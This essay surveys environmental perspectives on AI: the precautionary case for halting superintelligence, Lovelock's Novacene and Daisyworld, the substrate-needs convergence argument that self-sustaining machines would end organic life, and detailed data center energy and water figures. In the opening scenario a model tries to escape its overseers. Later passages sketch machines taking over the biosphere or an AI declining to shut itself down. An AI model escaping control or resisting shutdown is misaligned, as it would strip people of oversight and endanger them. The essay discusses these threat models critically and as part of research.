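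Suppose a company wants to train a model that would surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. If the previous model had repeatedly tried to escape its overseers' control, both forms would justify stopping. If tests had found nothing wrong but could not rule out a disaster, the weak form would let a government require outside testing and constant monitoring before anyone was hurt, but supporters of a ban would have to show that it would do more good than harm. The company could not start under the strong form. Because nobody yet knows how to prove that a system more capable than its makers will stay under control, the strong form would in practice ban such training indefinitely.

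### The cost of waiting

The main objection to the strong form is that refusing a technology is also risky. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against all serious risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, notes that AI's benefits and harms are equally uncertain, though the benefits could be large and the harms might be apocalyptic. If superhuman AI would cure diseases decades sooner, delaying it would cause deaths, which are also irreversible.

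McKibben accepted in 2023 that some patients might die waiting for a drug, but wrote that "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound". Whether it is sound depends on how many deaths a halt would cause and how much it would lower the chance of extinction. If a 20-year halt led to 5 million deaths a year, or 100 million in all, it would save lives on balance if it lowered that chance by more than 1.2 percentage points, given a world population of about 8.3 billion. If AI could instead have prevented nearly all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year from the start, the threshold would be about 14 points. Counting future generations would make both thresholds far smaller. In every case the halt must reduce the risk to be justified, and 20 years without safety research would lead to as many deaths as 20 years with it while reducing the risk much less.

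The best reply to Sunstein narrows the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should guard against the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would otherwise risk an unacceptable outcome. The threats must also be realistic. This version no longer forbids everything, because it treats missing a possible improvement differently from losing what one already has. It also reduces a problem that the philosopher Patrick Lin raises in Stanford CIS's *Can We Properly Prepare For The Risks Of Superintelligent AI?*, that a one-in-100-million chance of catastrophe overwhelms every other consideration. Many AI researchers think the danger from AI is far more likely than that.

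McKibben's claim that people already have enough closely resembles Gardiner's condition about gains. This claim is easier to accept for someone in Vermont, where McKibben lives, than for someone in a village without a clinic or anyone with a fatal disease.

Supporters of limits can partly avoid that difficulty by asking which benefits require superhuman AI. The prediction of protein structures, which McKibben's critics often cite, was done by a specialized program that a ban on superhuman systems would not affect. On climate, McKibben told Democracy Now! in *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence & Genetic Engineering Threaten to Destroy Humanity* (2019) that human brains had already produced good solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to think that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough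 to justify substantial risks. AI's recent mathematical proofs make the doubt about timing less convincing, but they don't show that a superintelligence would get a vaccine or a solar panel to the people who need it.

### Would a safe superintelligence be acceptable?

People who worry about existential risk agree with McKibben and Joy on several points. They deny that progress in AI is inevitable, think that competition pushes developers into risks few of them would choose alone, and often want to slow AI development. These shared views are enough for some joint protests.

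McKibben and many AI safety researchers disagree about what should happen if the safety research succeeds. Several founders of the AI safety field came from transhumanism, the movement that *Enough* attacks. McKibben quotes a speech in which Max More scolded Mother Nature for her mistakes. More was addressing the Extropians, who hoped technology would overcome aging and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading advocate of halting AI, took part in Extropian discussions in his youth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Many people in the field still hope that a controllable superintelligence would end disease and poverty, and they see a halt as a way for humanity to survive until it can be built.

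In McKibben's view, even a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction would leave people with less reason to do things for themselves. Kingsnorth would probably see perfect control of such a system as the final victory of what he calls the Machine. Degrowth writers would ask who owned the system and whether anyone could refuse to use it. Lovelock, by contrast, welcomed the prospect of intelligent machines.

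McKibben's practical position is milder than his philosophy. In early 2026 he endorsed a moratorium on data centers as a pause "before remaking society", but acknowledged that the country might eventually decide to build them. If it did, he wrote, developers should have to supply their own new clean energy.

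## AI as part of a living planet

McKibben wanted human beings to remain the standard for judging what matters, but James Lovelock cared more about the planet. He was fairly cheerful about machines replacing people as its most intelligent inhabitants, a view he set out in *Novacene* (2019), published the month he turned 100. The book grew out of the Gaia hypothesis, which he had proposed half a century earlier.

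### The Gaia hypothesis

In the 1960s NASA asked Lovelock, a chemist and inventor, to help look for life on Mars. He suggested studying the air instead of the soil. The Martian atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide and undergoes little chemical change. Earth's contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Lovelock concluded that living things did. In the 1970s he and the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed that life and its surroundings form a single system that keeps Earth habitable.

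Part of their evidence was the planet's temperature. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Lovelock's estimate that the sun has brightened by 20% in 3.5 billion years, enough to heat the surface to 50 °C and sterilize it. Lovelock credited life with preventing this, largely by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Much of that carbon is now in limestone and in chalk cliffs made of the shells of tiny sea creatures.

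Many biologists scorned Lovelock's theory. Natural selection favors organisms that leave more offspring, and Richard Dawkins could not see why it would favor any that looked after a planet. *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008) reports that Lovelock invented the model of that name to answer the charge that his theory needed organisms with foresight.

### Daisyworld

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagined a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, so they warm themselves and the planet. White daisies reflect more and cool both. The area *a* that either kind covers changes at the rate

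a × (xβ − γ)

where *x* is the share of the planet that is still bare, β is the growth rate and γ is the death rate, which they set at 0.3. Growth depends on the daisy's own temperature, *T*, in degrees Celsius:

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Daisies therefore grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. The share of sunlight that the planet reflects is an average over its surface:

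A = 0.5 × bare + 0.25 × black + 0.75 × white

The planet absorbs the rest and warms until it radiates as much energy as it takes in. A final rule makes black daisies 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

Suppose the sun starts out faint and slowly brightens. With Watson and Lovelock's values, nothing can grow until the sun reaches about 72% of its standard brightness. A few black daisies then survive and warm the ground, which lets them spread and warm it further, and the planet's temperature jumps from about 3 °C to 24 °C. Soon the black daisies are too warm to grow well, and white ones begin to compete with them.

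Black and white daisies can coexist only if they grow equally fast, because they compete for the same bare ground. Their growth rates match when both are equally far from the ideal temperature, with black daisies at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C. As the sun brightens further, white daisies gradually replace black ones. As brightness rises from 74% to 136% of its standard level, a lifeless planet would warm from about 5 °C to 51 °C, whereas Daisyworld cools from about 26 °C to 19 °C. Eventually only white daisies are left, and they can't spread any further. At about 156% they die out, and the temperature jumps from 31 °C to 62 °C.

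The daisies regulate the temperature without planning to. The regulation comes from the hump-shaped growth curve, because any change a species causes will eventually make conditions worse for that species and slow its spread. Watson and Lovelock tested this by adding white clouds that formed only above black daisies, so that black daisies now cooled the planet. The white daisies went extinct, but the black ones still kept the temperature steady.

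The Daisyworld model shows that a planet can regulate itself without intent, but Watson and Lovelock called the step from there to the claim that Earth does so "rather tenuous". Lenton and Lovelock (2001) let the daisies mutate and found that natural selection could widen the range of regulation. But real organisms have also upset the climate, and the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell concluded in *On Gaia* (2013) that the evidence didn't support the hypothesis. Watson came to suspect a selection effect, in which complex life evolves only on planets whose climates happen to stay stable, so anyone who asks why their planet's climate is stable must live on one of them.

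Scientists now generally accept the weaker claim, that living things strongly affect the air and climate. Lovelock's argument about AI relies on little more than that.

### Lovelock's argument in *Novacene*

Lovelock's co-author was the journalist Bryan Appleyard. Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, recalls that the publisher was baffled by the original 55,000-word text, and that he spent three months shortening and organizing it. The core argument has four premises:

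1. Electronic beings will arise from today's AI systems. Lovelock calls them cyborgs, although they contain no flesh. They will design and copy themselves, and will evolve by natural selection.
2. They will think about 10,000 times faster than people.
3. They will need a cool planet too.
4. Organic life keeps the planet cool, so they will preserve it, including people.

Lovelock concluded that people and machines would not go to war. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote in an extract that Nautilus published as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020).

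The first premise looks half right so far. Lovelock took encouragement from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess without studying human games, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But machines cannot yet reproduce without the people who run mines, chip factories and power stations. Companies also choose which models to copy, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. The London Review of Books objected that Lovelock relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, just as it was slowing down. The slowdown turned out to matter less than it seemed, because companies bought more chips.

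Lovelock got the figure of 10,000 from his claim, in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, that signals travel that much faster along copper wire than along nerves. Fast signals don't guarantee fast thought, since a brain does billions of things at once and a computer may need many steps to match it. But his argument would still hold with a much smaller number, and might even be stronger, because very fast thinkers have less reason to worry about slow dangers.

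The third premise depends on a temperature of 47 °C. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock argued that if Earth's average temperature rose that high, water vapor from the oceans would trap still more heat until the planet resembled Venus, and even silicon-based intelligence could not survive. Chips in ordinary servers often run hotter than 47 °C, so the danger to machines would come from the further heating. The average is now about 15 °C, and Lovelock thought it very unlikely to get near 47 °C in the imaginable future. But he feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might disable the cooling system of an already warm planet.

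His other reason was the brightening sun, which he expected to overwhelm life in several hundred million years. To a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than people, even 100 million years would feel like a trillion. Lovelock admitted to Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that cyborgs "may not worry" about such a distant future. They might also want a much colder planet than people do, because cold makes computing more efficient. People and cyborgs could therefore agree on avoiding 47 °C but disagree about keeping the planet at 15 °C.

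The fourth premise is the weakest. Forests and plankton cool the planet and repair themselves without help, and nobody knows how to replace everything they do, so cautious machines would probably leave them alone at first. But Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that cyborgs could put up mirrors to block sunlight, and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that they would probably use other kinds of geoengineering too. Climate modelers estimate that blocking roughly 2% of sunlight would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Although that would be a huge project for people, it might be routine for the cyborgs Lovelock described.

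Even if machines needed a biosphere, they would need plankton far more than people. When BBC Science Focus asked why cyborgs would need humans, Lovelock answered that people contribute intelligence to the system, though by his own account intelligence is what cyborgs would have most of. He also wrote that cyborgs would need organic life "initially, at least", which Powell took to mean that AI might later remake the planet in ways that could kill us.

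### Would it be good to be kept like plants?

Lovelock expected cyborgs to see people much as people see plants, as living things that hardly seem to move or think. He found this reassuring. He pointed out that Londoners visit the botanical gardens at Kew because they like plants, and suggested that cyborgs might enjoy looking at collections of live humans.

However, Kew's own scientists estimated in 2023 that 45% of known flowering plants might be at risk of extinction. The main reason is that people want the land for something else, and almost none of them hate plants. A botanical garden can also save a species by keeping a few dozen specimens, so cyborgs could preserve humanity in Lovelock's sense even if nearly everyone alive today died without descendants.

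People kept on display would have no say over their future, even if they all lived comfortably. Many AI safety researchers would call that an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. McKibben would object for the simpler reason that people on display would have little left to do.

Lovelock was less troubled because he cared more about understanding than about the species that had it. He believed that humans were the only intelligent beings in the universe and that cyborgs would continue their work of understanding it. This would presumably be much comfort only if the machines were conscious, which Lovelock assumed without explaining why. The London Review of Books objected on political grounds that if everything people do to the planet is a stage in Gaia's evolution, nobody is to blame for climate change and its victims have nobody to complain to.

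### Cybernetic meadows and planetary computers

The idea that nature and computers could exist in harmony predates Lovelock. Richard Brautigan gave away copies of his poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* in San Francisco in 1967. It describes a "cybernetic meadow" where animals and computers live together peacefully and people, freed from work, return to nature. Readers still disagree about whether he was joking. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the poem's title, omitting "All Watched Over by".

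Stewart Brand took a similar hope into the environmental movement. In his *Whole Earth Catalog*, first published in 1968, he recommended tools to people setting up communes and told them, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." His next magazine published Margulis and Lovelock on Gaia in 1975. He later argued for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, much as the ecomodernists do. He also called the message of *Novacene* even more profound than Gaia theory.

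Kevin Kelly edited Brand's publications before helping to start *Wired*. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he called all technology together the "technium" and described it as a seventh kingdom of life that continues evolution by other means. Lovelock also thought of cyborgs as a new kingdom, but Kelly doubts that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will surpass people. He expects many kinds of artificial minds that are good at different things. Even if technology is a product of evolution, it could still be harmful, as smallpox was.

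Benjamin Bratton, an American design theorist, focuses on computers that already exist. *The Stack* (2015) describes them as one accidental structure that covers the planet, from the mines at the bottom to the users at the top. Bratton points out that scientists know about climate change thanks to satellites, sensors and simulations, so the idea of a planet in trouble comes partly from computing. He wants people to use this machinery to manage the whole Earth deliberately, as Pinchot wanted to manage forests. But emissions have risen even though governments have had good climate models since the 1980s.

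In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker set a stricter test, asking whether a whole planet can acquire knowledge and use it to keep itself going. They divide a planet's history into four stages. In the first, an immature biosphere, life exists but has little influence on the planet. In the second, a mature biosphere such as Earth has had for a couple of billion years, life helps maintain the conditions it needs. They place Earth today in the third stage, an immature technosphere, which uses up the systems that support it. The fourth stage is a mature technosphere, which would maintain those systems.

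By that standard, a brilliant AI model powered by unfiltered gas turbines adds nothing to the planet's intelligence. The scheme usefully distinguishes clever machines from a well-run planet, two ideas that Lovelock tended to merge. But it is still a proposal, based on one planet that has never reached the fourth stage.

*Ways of Being* (2022), by the British artist and writer James Bridle, opens in northwestern Greece, where oil prospectors were using AI to decide where to drill. Bridle argues that companies have a narrow idea of intelligence, so they have built AI in their own image, as something that competes and extracts. Octopuses, slime molds and forests solve problems in other ways, and Bridle hopes that the arrival of AI, a strange new kind of mind, will make people notice the other kinds already around them.

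### Listening to animals

Several groups are trying to use AI to understand what animals communicate. Project CETI, founded in 2020, records sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. The whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analyzed almost 9,000 codas with statistical and machine-learning methods. They found that whales combine 18 rhythms with five tempos, stretch some codas slightly to match a partner's, and sometimes add an extra click. This gives them many more distinct signals than biologists had recognized. Nobody knows what any of the combinations mean, or whether they mean anything by themselves.

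A study of elephants that year came closer to identifying what animal calls mean. Michael Pardo and colleagues trained a program on 469 rumbles from wild elephants in Kenya to predict which elephant each call was addressed to. It was right 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% when they scrambled the data. They then played recordings to 17 elephants, who approached the loudspeaker faster when the call had been addressed to them. The elephants seem to use something like names, although the team could not isolate the part of a rumble that carries the name.

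Other projects use the method behind chatbots. Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, learns to predict the next sound in a dolphin's sequence, and the non-profit Earth Species Project is training a general model on the sounds of many species. However, a chatbot learns from trillions of words that its engineers can read, so they can check its output. A whale model has only a few thousand codas to learn from, and there is no dictionary for them. It might produce fluent clicks that neither the researchers nor the program understood. Playback tests like Pardo's, though slow, are therefore essential.

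Environmentalists hope that people will treat animals better once they understand them. One precedent is Roger Payne's 1970 album of humpback whale songs, which helped make whaling unpopular before governments agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling. In 2025 César Rodríguez-Garavito, David Gruber and colleagues argued that evidence about whale communication could also strengthen legal claims, for instance against noise from ships. But Payne's listeners were moved without understanding the songs, and most people can recognize the fear in a pig's squeal and still eat pork. Translating animal communication may help most with animals that people already like. It could also help poachers, who could use it to call elephants by name.

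### The argument that machines would end organic life

All these writers assume that machines and living things can share a planet. Forrest Landry, an American philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, a Dutch organizer in the AI safety movement, think that self-sufficient machines would eventually kill everything else on it. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material of which something is made. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lays it out in nine steps, which reduce to six:

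1. Machines that could maintain themselves without people would consist of a changing population of parts, including programs, chips and factories.
2. No system can foresee everything its parts will do, so some will behave in ways that nobody intended.
3. Some of these accidents will help the parts last longer or get copied more often, and such parts will become more common.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
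5. The machines will therefore gradually change their surroundings to suit the making and running of machines, whatever goals their designers gave them.
6. Those surroundings will be deadly to organic life.

Remmelt Ellen uses temperature as an example in *The Control Problem*. Making chips requires heat above 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when extremely cold, but a human body can survive neither. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, adds that machines would be better off without oxygen because it causes rust. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years.

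Landry also rejects the idea that people could be kept as exhibits. Humans would need a barrier to keep out the machines' environment, and only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. People would have nothing to offer in return, and a single hole at any time in the future could be fatal. One reader of Yen's summary objected that this argument assumes the machines don't care about people, when the question is whether designers could make them care.

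The Daisyworld model gives Landry and Ellen some support. When Watson and Lovelock added clouds to it, the planet kept regulating its temperature while the white daisies disappeared. A self-regulating planet preserves whatever does the regulating, so if machines took over that role, nothing in the model would protect people. Earth's history also offers a precedent. Lovelock compared the arrival of cyborgs to the arrival of the first organisms to release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them.

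The sixth step is less secure than Ellen suggests. Chip factories already melt silicon near towns without the heat harming anyone, because they keep it inside the furnace. Ellen accepts that machines could control temperature locally, but thinks they would need countless other conditions that they could not track. He names few of these, so it is hard to judge how many would be lethal.

The main objection is to step 4, which both sides regard as the crux. In the discussion below *What if alignment is not enough*, one critic replied that small errors need not build up, because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and can add backups. The critic added that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. Another critic told Ellen that many copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any that had changed, which would make lasting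 corruption almost impossible.

Ellen agrees that error correction works for stray bits in a computer's memory, but not for the unforeseen effects of a whole industrial system. He adds that a checking system removes the errors it can detect and leaves the rest to spread. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in a similar way. Cancer is a closer comparison, because it arises when a body's own cells start to multiply at the body's expense. Yet bowhead whales have far more cells than people do and can live for 200 years, so stronger controls on cells have evolved in larger bodies. Landry and Ellen have to show that no designer could do as well as evolution.

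The theory's defenders haven't shown that it is true yet. Ellen says there is a formal argument, but when a reader asked for a link to the proof, he replied that people first needed to spend time understanding the premises. Petillo claims only that the theory is plausible, which seems fair. A critic pointed out that if the theory were true, an AI that cared about people could work this out and shut itself down. The defenders answered that the AI might have other goals by then.

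Landry and Ellen conclude that nobody should ever build such machines. Someone who rejects step 4 could still support a narrower rule against letting AI run the whole chain from mine to chip factory without people, because the process Landry and Ellen fear can't begin until machines can replace their own parts.

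## How much energy, water and carbon AI uses

Most environmental groups worry more about what data centers are doing to the planet now than about what machines might do to it in 500 years. Their case depends heavily on figures, and writers critical of AI have got some of the best-known ones badly wrong.

### Totals for the world and the United States

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) In April 2026 the agency expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the total. By November its main forecast for 2030 was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

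Much of the electricity data centers use goes to ordinary computing rather than AI. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers, which hold large numbers of specialized chips, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. Their share of all data center electricity would rise from less than a third in 2025 to about half in 2030. The split is approximate, since some AI runs in ordinary data centers.

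The most detailed figures for the United States come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect use to reach 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. AI servers would account for 55% of the 2030 total, not counting the power used to cool them.

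This forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's global one. If both were right, the United States would use about two thirds of the world's data center electricity in 2030, up from a little under half in 2024. The IEA's forecast for the country, from early 2025, was only about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will install.

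The IEA expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Each unit of electricity they use would therefore produce about 15% less carbon on average. Power sources would vary by region, with natural gas supplying around 60% of the power for large American data centers in 2030, coal nearly half of the power for China's AI data centers, and renewables about 70% of demand in the European Union. The IEA's April projection that emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035 implies that they are now around 175 million tonnes, or roughly half a percent of the world's energy-related emissions.

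### How earlier forecasts fared

Some forecasts were too high. In early 2024 the IEA said that data centers' global electricity consumption could more than double by 2026, and Fortune and many other outlets repeated the warning. That was the top of the agency's range, which also included cryptocurrency mining, and actual consumption is well below it.

The IEA's forecast for the United States from the same time was too low. It expected consumption to grow from around 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, according to the extract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The growth rates in Smith and colleagues imply about 300 TWh for 2026. Smith and colleagues also put consumption in 2024 below what the IEA had assumed for 2022, so the agency overestimated the starting point and underestimated the growth.

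Berkeley Lab's previous forecast, from December 2024, has held up fairly well. Consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the forecast range, mainly because companies had installed fewer AI chips than the data showed at the time, but the new estimate for 2028 is in the middle of the range. Other forecasters have raised their forecasts. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, now expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it projected in 2024.

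Berkeley Lab and the IEA both start with the number of servers that manufacturers ship, multiply by the average power of each, and add cooling and other overhead. The hardest part is estimating how busy the servers are. For a server that is busy for a fraction *u* of the time,

average power = (power when busy × *u*) + (power when idle × (1 − *u*))

A server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, and is busy 20% of the time, averages 3.6 kilowatts. If it is busy 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 5.1 kilowatts. Smith and colleagues found that a similar change in their assumptions raised the 2030 total by a fifth. Industry experts told them that servers answering users' requests sit idle much of the time, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours, but there was no reliable data to check this.

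Announced projects are a much worse guide to future demand than shipments. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centers, had asked the grid operator for more than 230 gigawatts of connections by January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for the same project, so campaigners who add up applications will overstate future demand, and so will companies that use them to argue for new power plants.

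### What goes into a per-request figure

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. This measurement included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and the building's cooling and power losses. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, so published figures for the same request can differ by more than a factor of two depending on what they include.

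Other figures for short text requests are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT request used 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain how the company had calculated this. Microsoft researchers got the same number as a median for very large models. The IEA still relied on these three figures in 2026, but thought they were probably already too high. Google said its energy per request had fallen 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

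The median energy per request is a poor guide to total energy use when a few requests are very large. Suppose 99 people each ask a question that uses 0.24 watt-hours, and one person runs a coding agent that uses 50 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 0.74, and the agent accounts for two thirds of the energy. The IEA's highest estimate for agents, roughly a thousand times the energy of a short text answer, assumes only four to six calls to the model. Agents can now work for hours, so many of their tasks will use more energy than that.

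Short requests use too little electricity to explain why companies are building so many data centers. The IEA calculated that 10 billion requests a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would take about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. The rest of AI's electricity must go to other things, such as training, video, agents and business software. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power of American AI servers in 2024 and will take 20% in 2030. No company that published a per-request figure has said how it divides its computing among these activities.

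### Withdrawn water and consumed water

Water withdrawn is water taken from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply. Water consumed is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. A power plant that draws river water for cooling and returns it slightly warmer withdraws a lot but consumes little, while a data center with evaporative cooling consumes most of what it withdraws.

Most of the water AI consumes evaporates at power plants rather than at data centers. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) writes that only about 15% evaporates on site in the United States, a figure he takes from a paper by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The off-site share includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and Masley objects that the researchers ignored the rain those reservoirs collect.

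Google measured 0.26 milliliters of water use for the median Gemini request, about five drops. That figure leaves out the water used by power plants. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, the Riverside paper, includes it, and Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the paper, criticized Google for the omission. Ren was right that the figure was incomplete, but the missing water is a small amount in absolute terms. American power plants evaporate very roughly 3 to 4 milliliters per watt-hour, so including them would bring the total to about 1 milliliter per request.

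In July 2025, the French company Mistral reported that a page-long answer used 45 milliliters of water, 170 times Google's figure. Mistral's number is higher partly because it includes water used in making the servers. Neither number is wrong, but printing them side by side makes Mistral look far more wasteful than Google.

### The bottle of water

In 2023 Pengfei Li, Ren and colleagues estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consumed a 500-milliliter bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 responses, depending on when and where it ran, according to Domus' *ChatGPT consumes more water than expected* (2024). That is 10 to 50 milliliters per response, including the water consumed at power plants. The best-known claim about AI and the environment, that each request uses a bottle of water, overstates this estimate.

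In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, published a much larger figure for a newer model, GPT-4. Fortune repeated it as 519 milliliters of water for a 100-word email. The Post also estimated that the email used 140 watt-hours of electricity, about 400 times the average that OpenAI later gave for a ChatGPT request. Many people then repeated the water figure as one bottle per request, without mentioning the model or the length of the email.

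Ren told Sentient that the 2024 water estimate combined water figures disclosed by technology companies with an energy estimate from EcoLogits, an organization that tracks AI's energy use. Masley argues in *I might have found the specific way* that the water estimate contained a calculation error and was 50 to 250 times too high. EcoLogits now gives 6.11 milliliters for an email written with a 2026 version of ChatGPT, or 1.2% of a bottle. Ren attributes the change to new methods and data, and notes that it also fits the efficiency gains Google has reported. He has said people should not apply the 2024 figure to today's systems.

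### The error in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, contained an even larger mistake about the Google data center that residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, fought in court. Hao wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 people.

Andy Masley noticed that this could not be right. He headed a group in Washington, D.C., for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and had spent months checking claims about AI's water use, according to WIRED (2025). The book's notes listed the district's annual consumption as 5,097,946 liters. Divided by the population and the days in a year, that is less than a fifth of a liter per person per day, too little even for drinking.

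The Chilean government document that Hao relied on had labeled cubic meters as liters, which understated the volumes by a factor of 1,000. Hao (2025) confirmed the error, thanked Masley and published the correct arithmetic. Google's application allowed for 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. The people of Cerrillos used 5.10 billion liters in 2019, so the data center could have used about 4.5% more than they did.

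Masley had a second objection, which Hao did not accept. The 169 liters a second was the most that Google could draw, and companies usually apply for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. On that basis the Chilean data center would have used about 3% of the water supplied by the local system, which serves some 650,000 people. (Masley's post gets the data center's annual total slightly wrong when multiplying up from the daily one, but the corrected result still rounds to 3%.)

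Hao replied that lowering the figure would be speculation because the data center did not yet exist, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, cited climate change when it asked officials in Aragon, Spain, for 48% more water at three existing data centers. Hao's corrected sentence accurately says that the planned data center "could use" the full limit, but readers would learn more from seeing both the limit and the likely use.

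Hao also corrected a worldwide figure. The book said that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but that was the Riverside researchers' estimate of the water withdrawn, mostly by power plants. They estimated consumption at 100 to 158 billion gallons. Masley later praised Hao for correcting both errors.

### Fifty requests and one campus

Masley's main argument is that an individual's chatbot use consumes very little energy. People often told him that a chatbot request used as much energy as ten Google searches, and he replied that ten searches use almost nothing. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he said nobody would reproach a friend for making a thousand searches in a day. In a 2026 essay, he compares giving up a chatbot for the climate to stopping the microwave a few seconds early.

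The arithmetic supports him for short requests. Someone who sends 50 requests a day, at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours each, uses 12 watt-hours a day, or 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year. The IEA equates a 100-megawatt data center with 100,000 households, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours per household per year, a little below the American average. The requests would add 0.05% to that, about what the household uses in four and a half hours.

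A one-gigawatt campus running at 80% load uses 0.8 gigawatts × 8,760 hours, or about 7 TWh a year. That is as much as 800,000 of the same households use, and more than the roughly 5 TWh used by all the homes, offices and shops in San Francisco. The table adds two less certain cases. In one, each request starts an agent that uses 50 watt-hours. In the other, the campus runs at half its capacity, which Smith and colleagues consider typical of data centers' current grid connections.

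| Use | Electricity per year | Compared with a household |
|---|---|---|
| 50 short requests a day | 4.4 kWh | 0.05% |
| 50 agent tasks a day | 913 kWh | 10% |
| 1 GW campus at 50% load | 4.4 TWh | 500,000 households |
| 1 GW campus at 80% load | 7.0 TWh | 800,000 households |

Masley and the campaigners can therefore both cite true numbers, because he is addressing people who feel guilty about using a chatbot, while they are addressing utilities that have to find power for a new data center campus. A campaigner would be wrong to tell a chatbot user that their questions are draining the grid, and Masley's comparison would be misleading if someone used it to reassure a utility.

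At 80% load, the campus could answer about 80 billion short requests a day, or nearly ten for every person alive. By comparison, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion requests a day in mid-2025. People who feel guilty about asking short questions are mostly worrying about the wrong use of AI. But based on the agent row, a programmer who keeps several agents working all day may use more electricity on AI than on lighting.

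### Where averages mislead

Data centers use 1.5% of the world's electricity but as much as 20–30% in the states and regions where they cluster, according to the IEA. The effect on electricity bills depends on whether those places have spare power. Where they do, a large new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants, which can lower everyone's rates. A 2025 study by Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that American states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases up to 2024.

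Where power is scarce, data centers can raise other customers' bills. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost for 2025–26. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. This is compatible with the national study, because that study covered years when much of the country still had spare capacity.

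Air pollution is even more local, because nitrogen oxides and fine particles harm people downwind, while carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Residents in Memphis fear this kind of harm. A third of the data centers planned in the United States would generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to a study reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The IEA estimates that such on-site plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centers will use, to keep the power on when a turbine fails.

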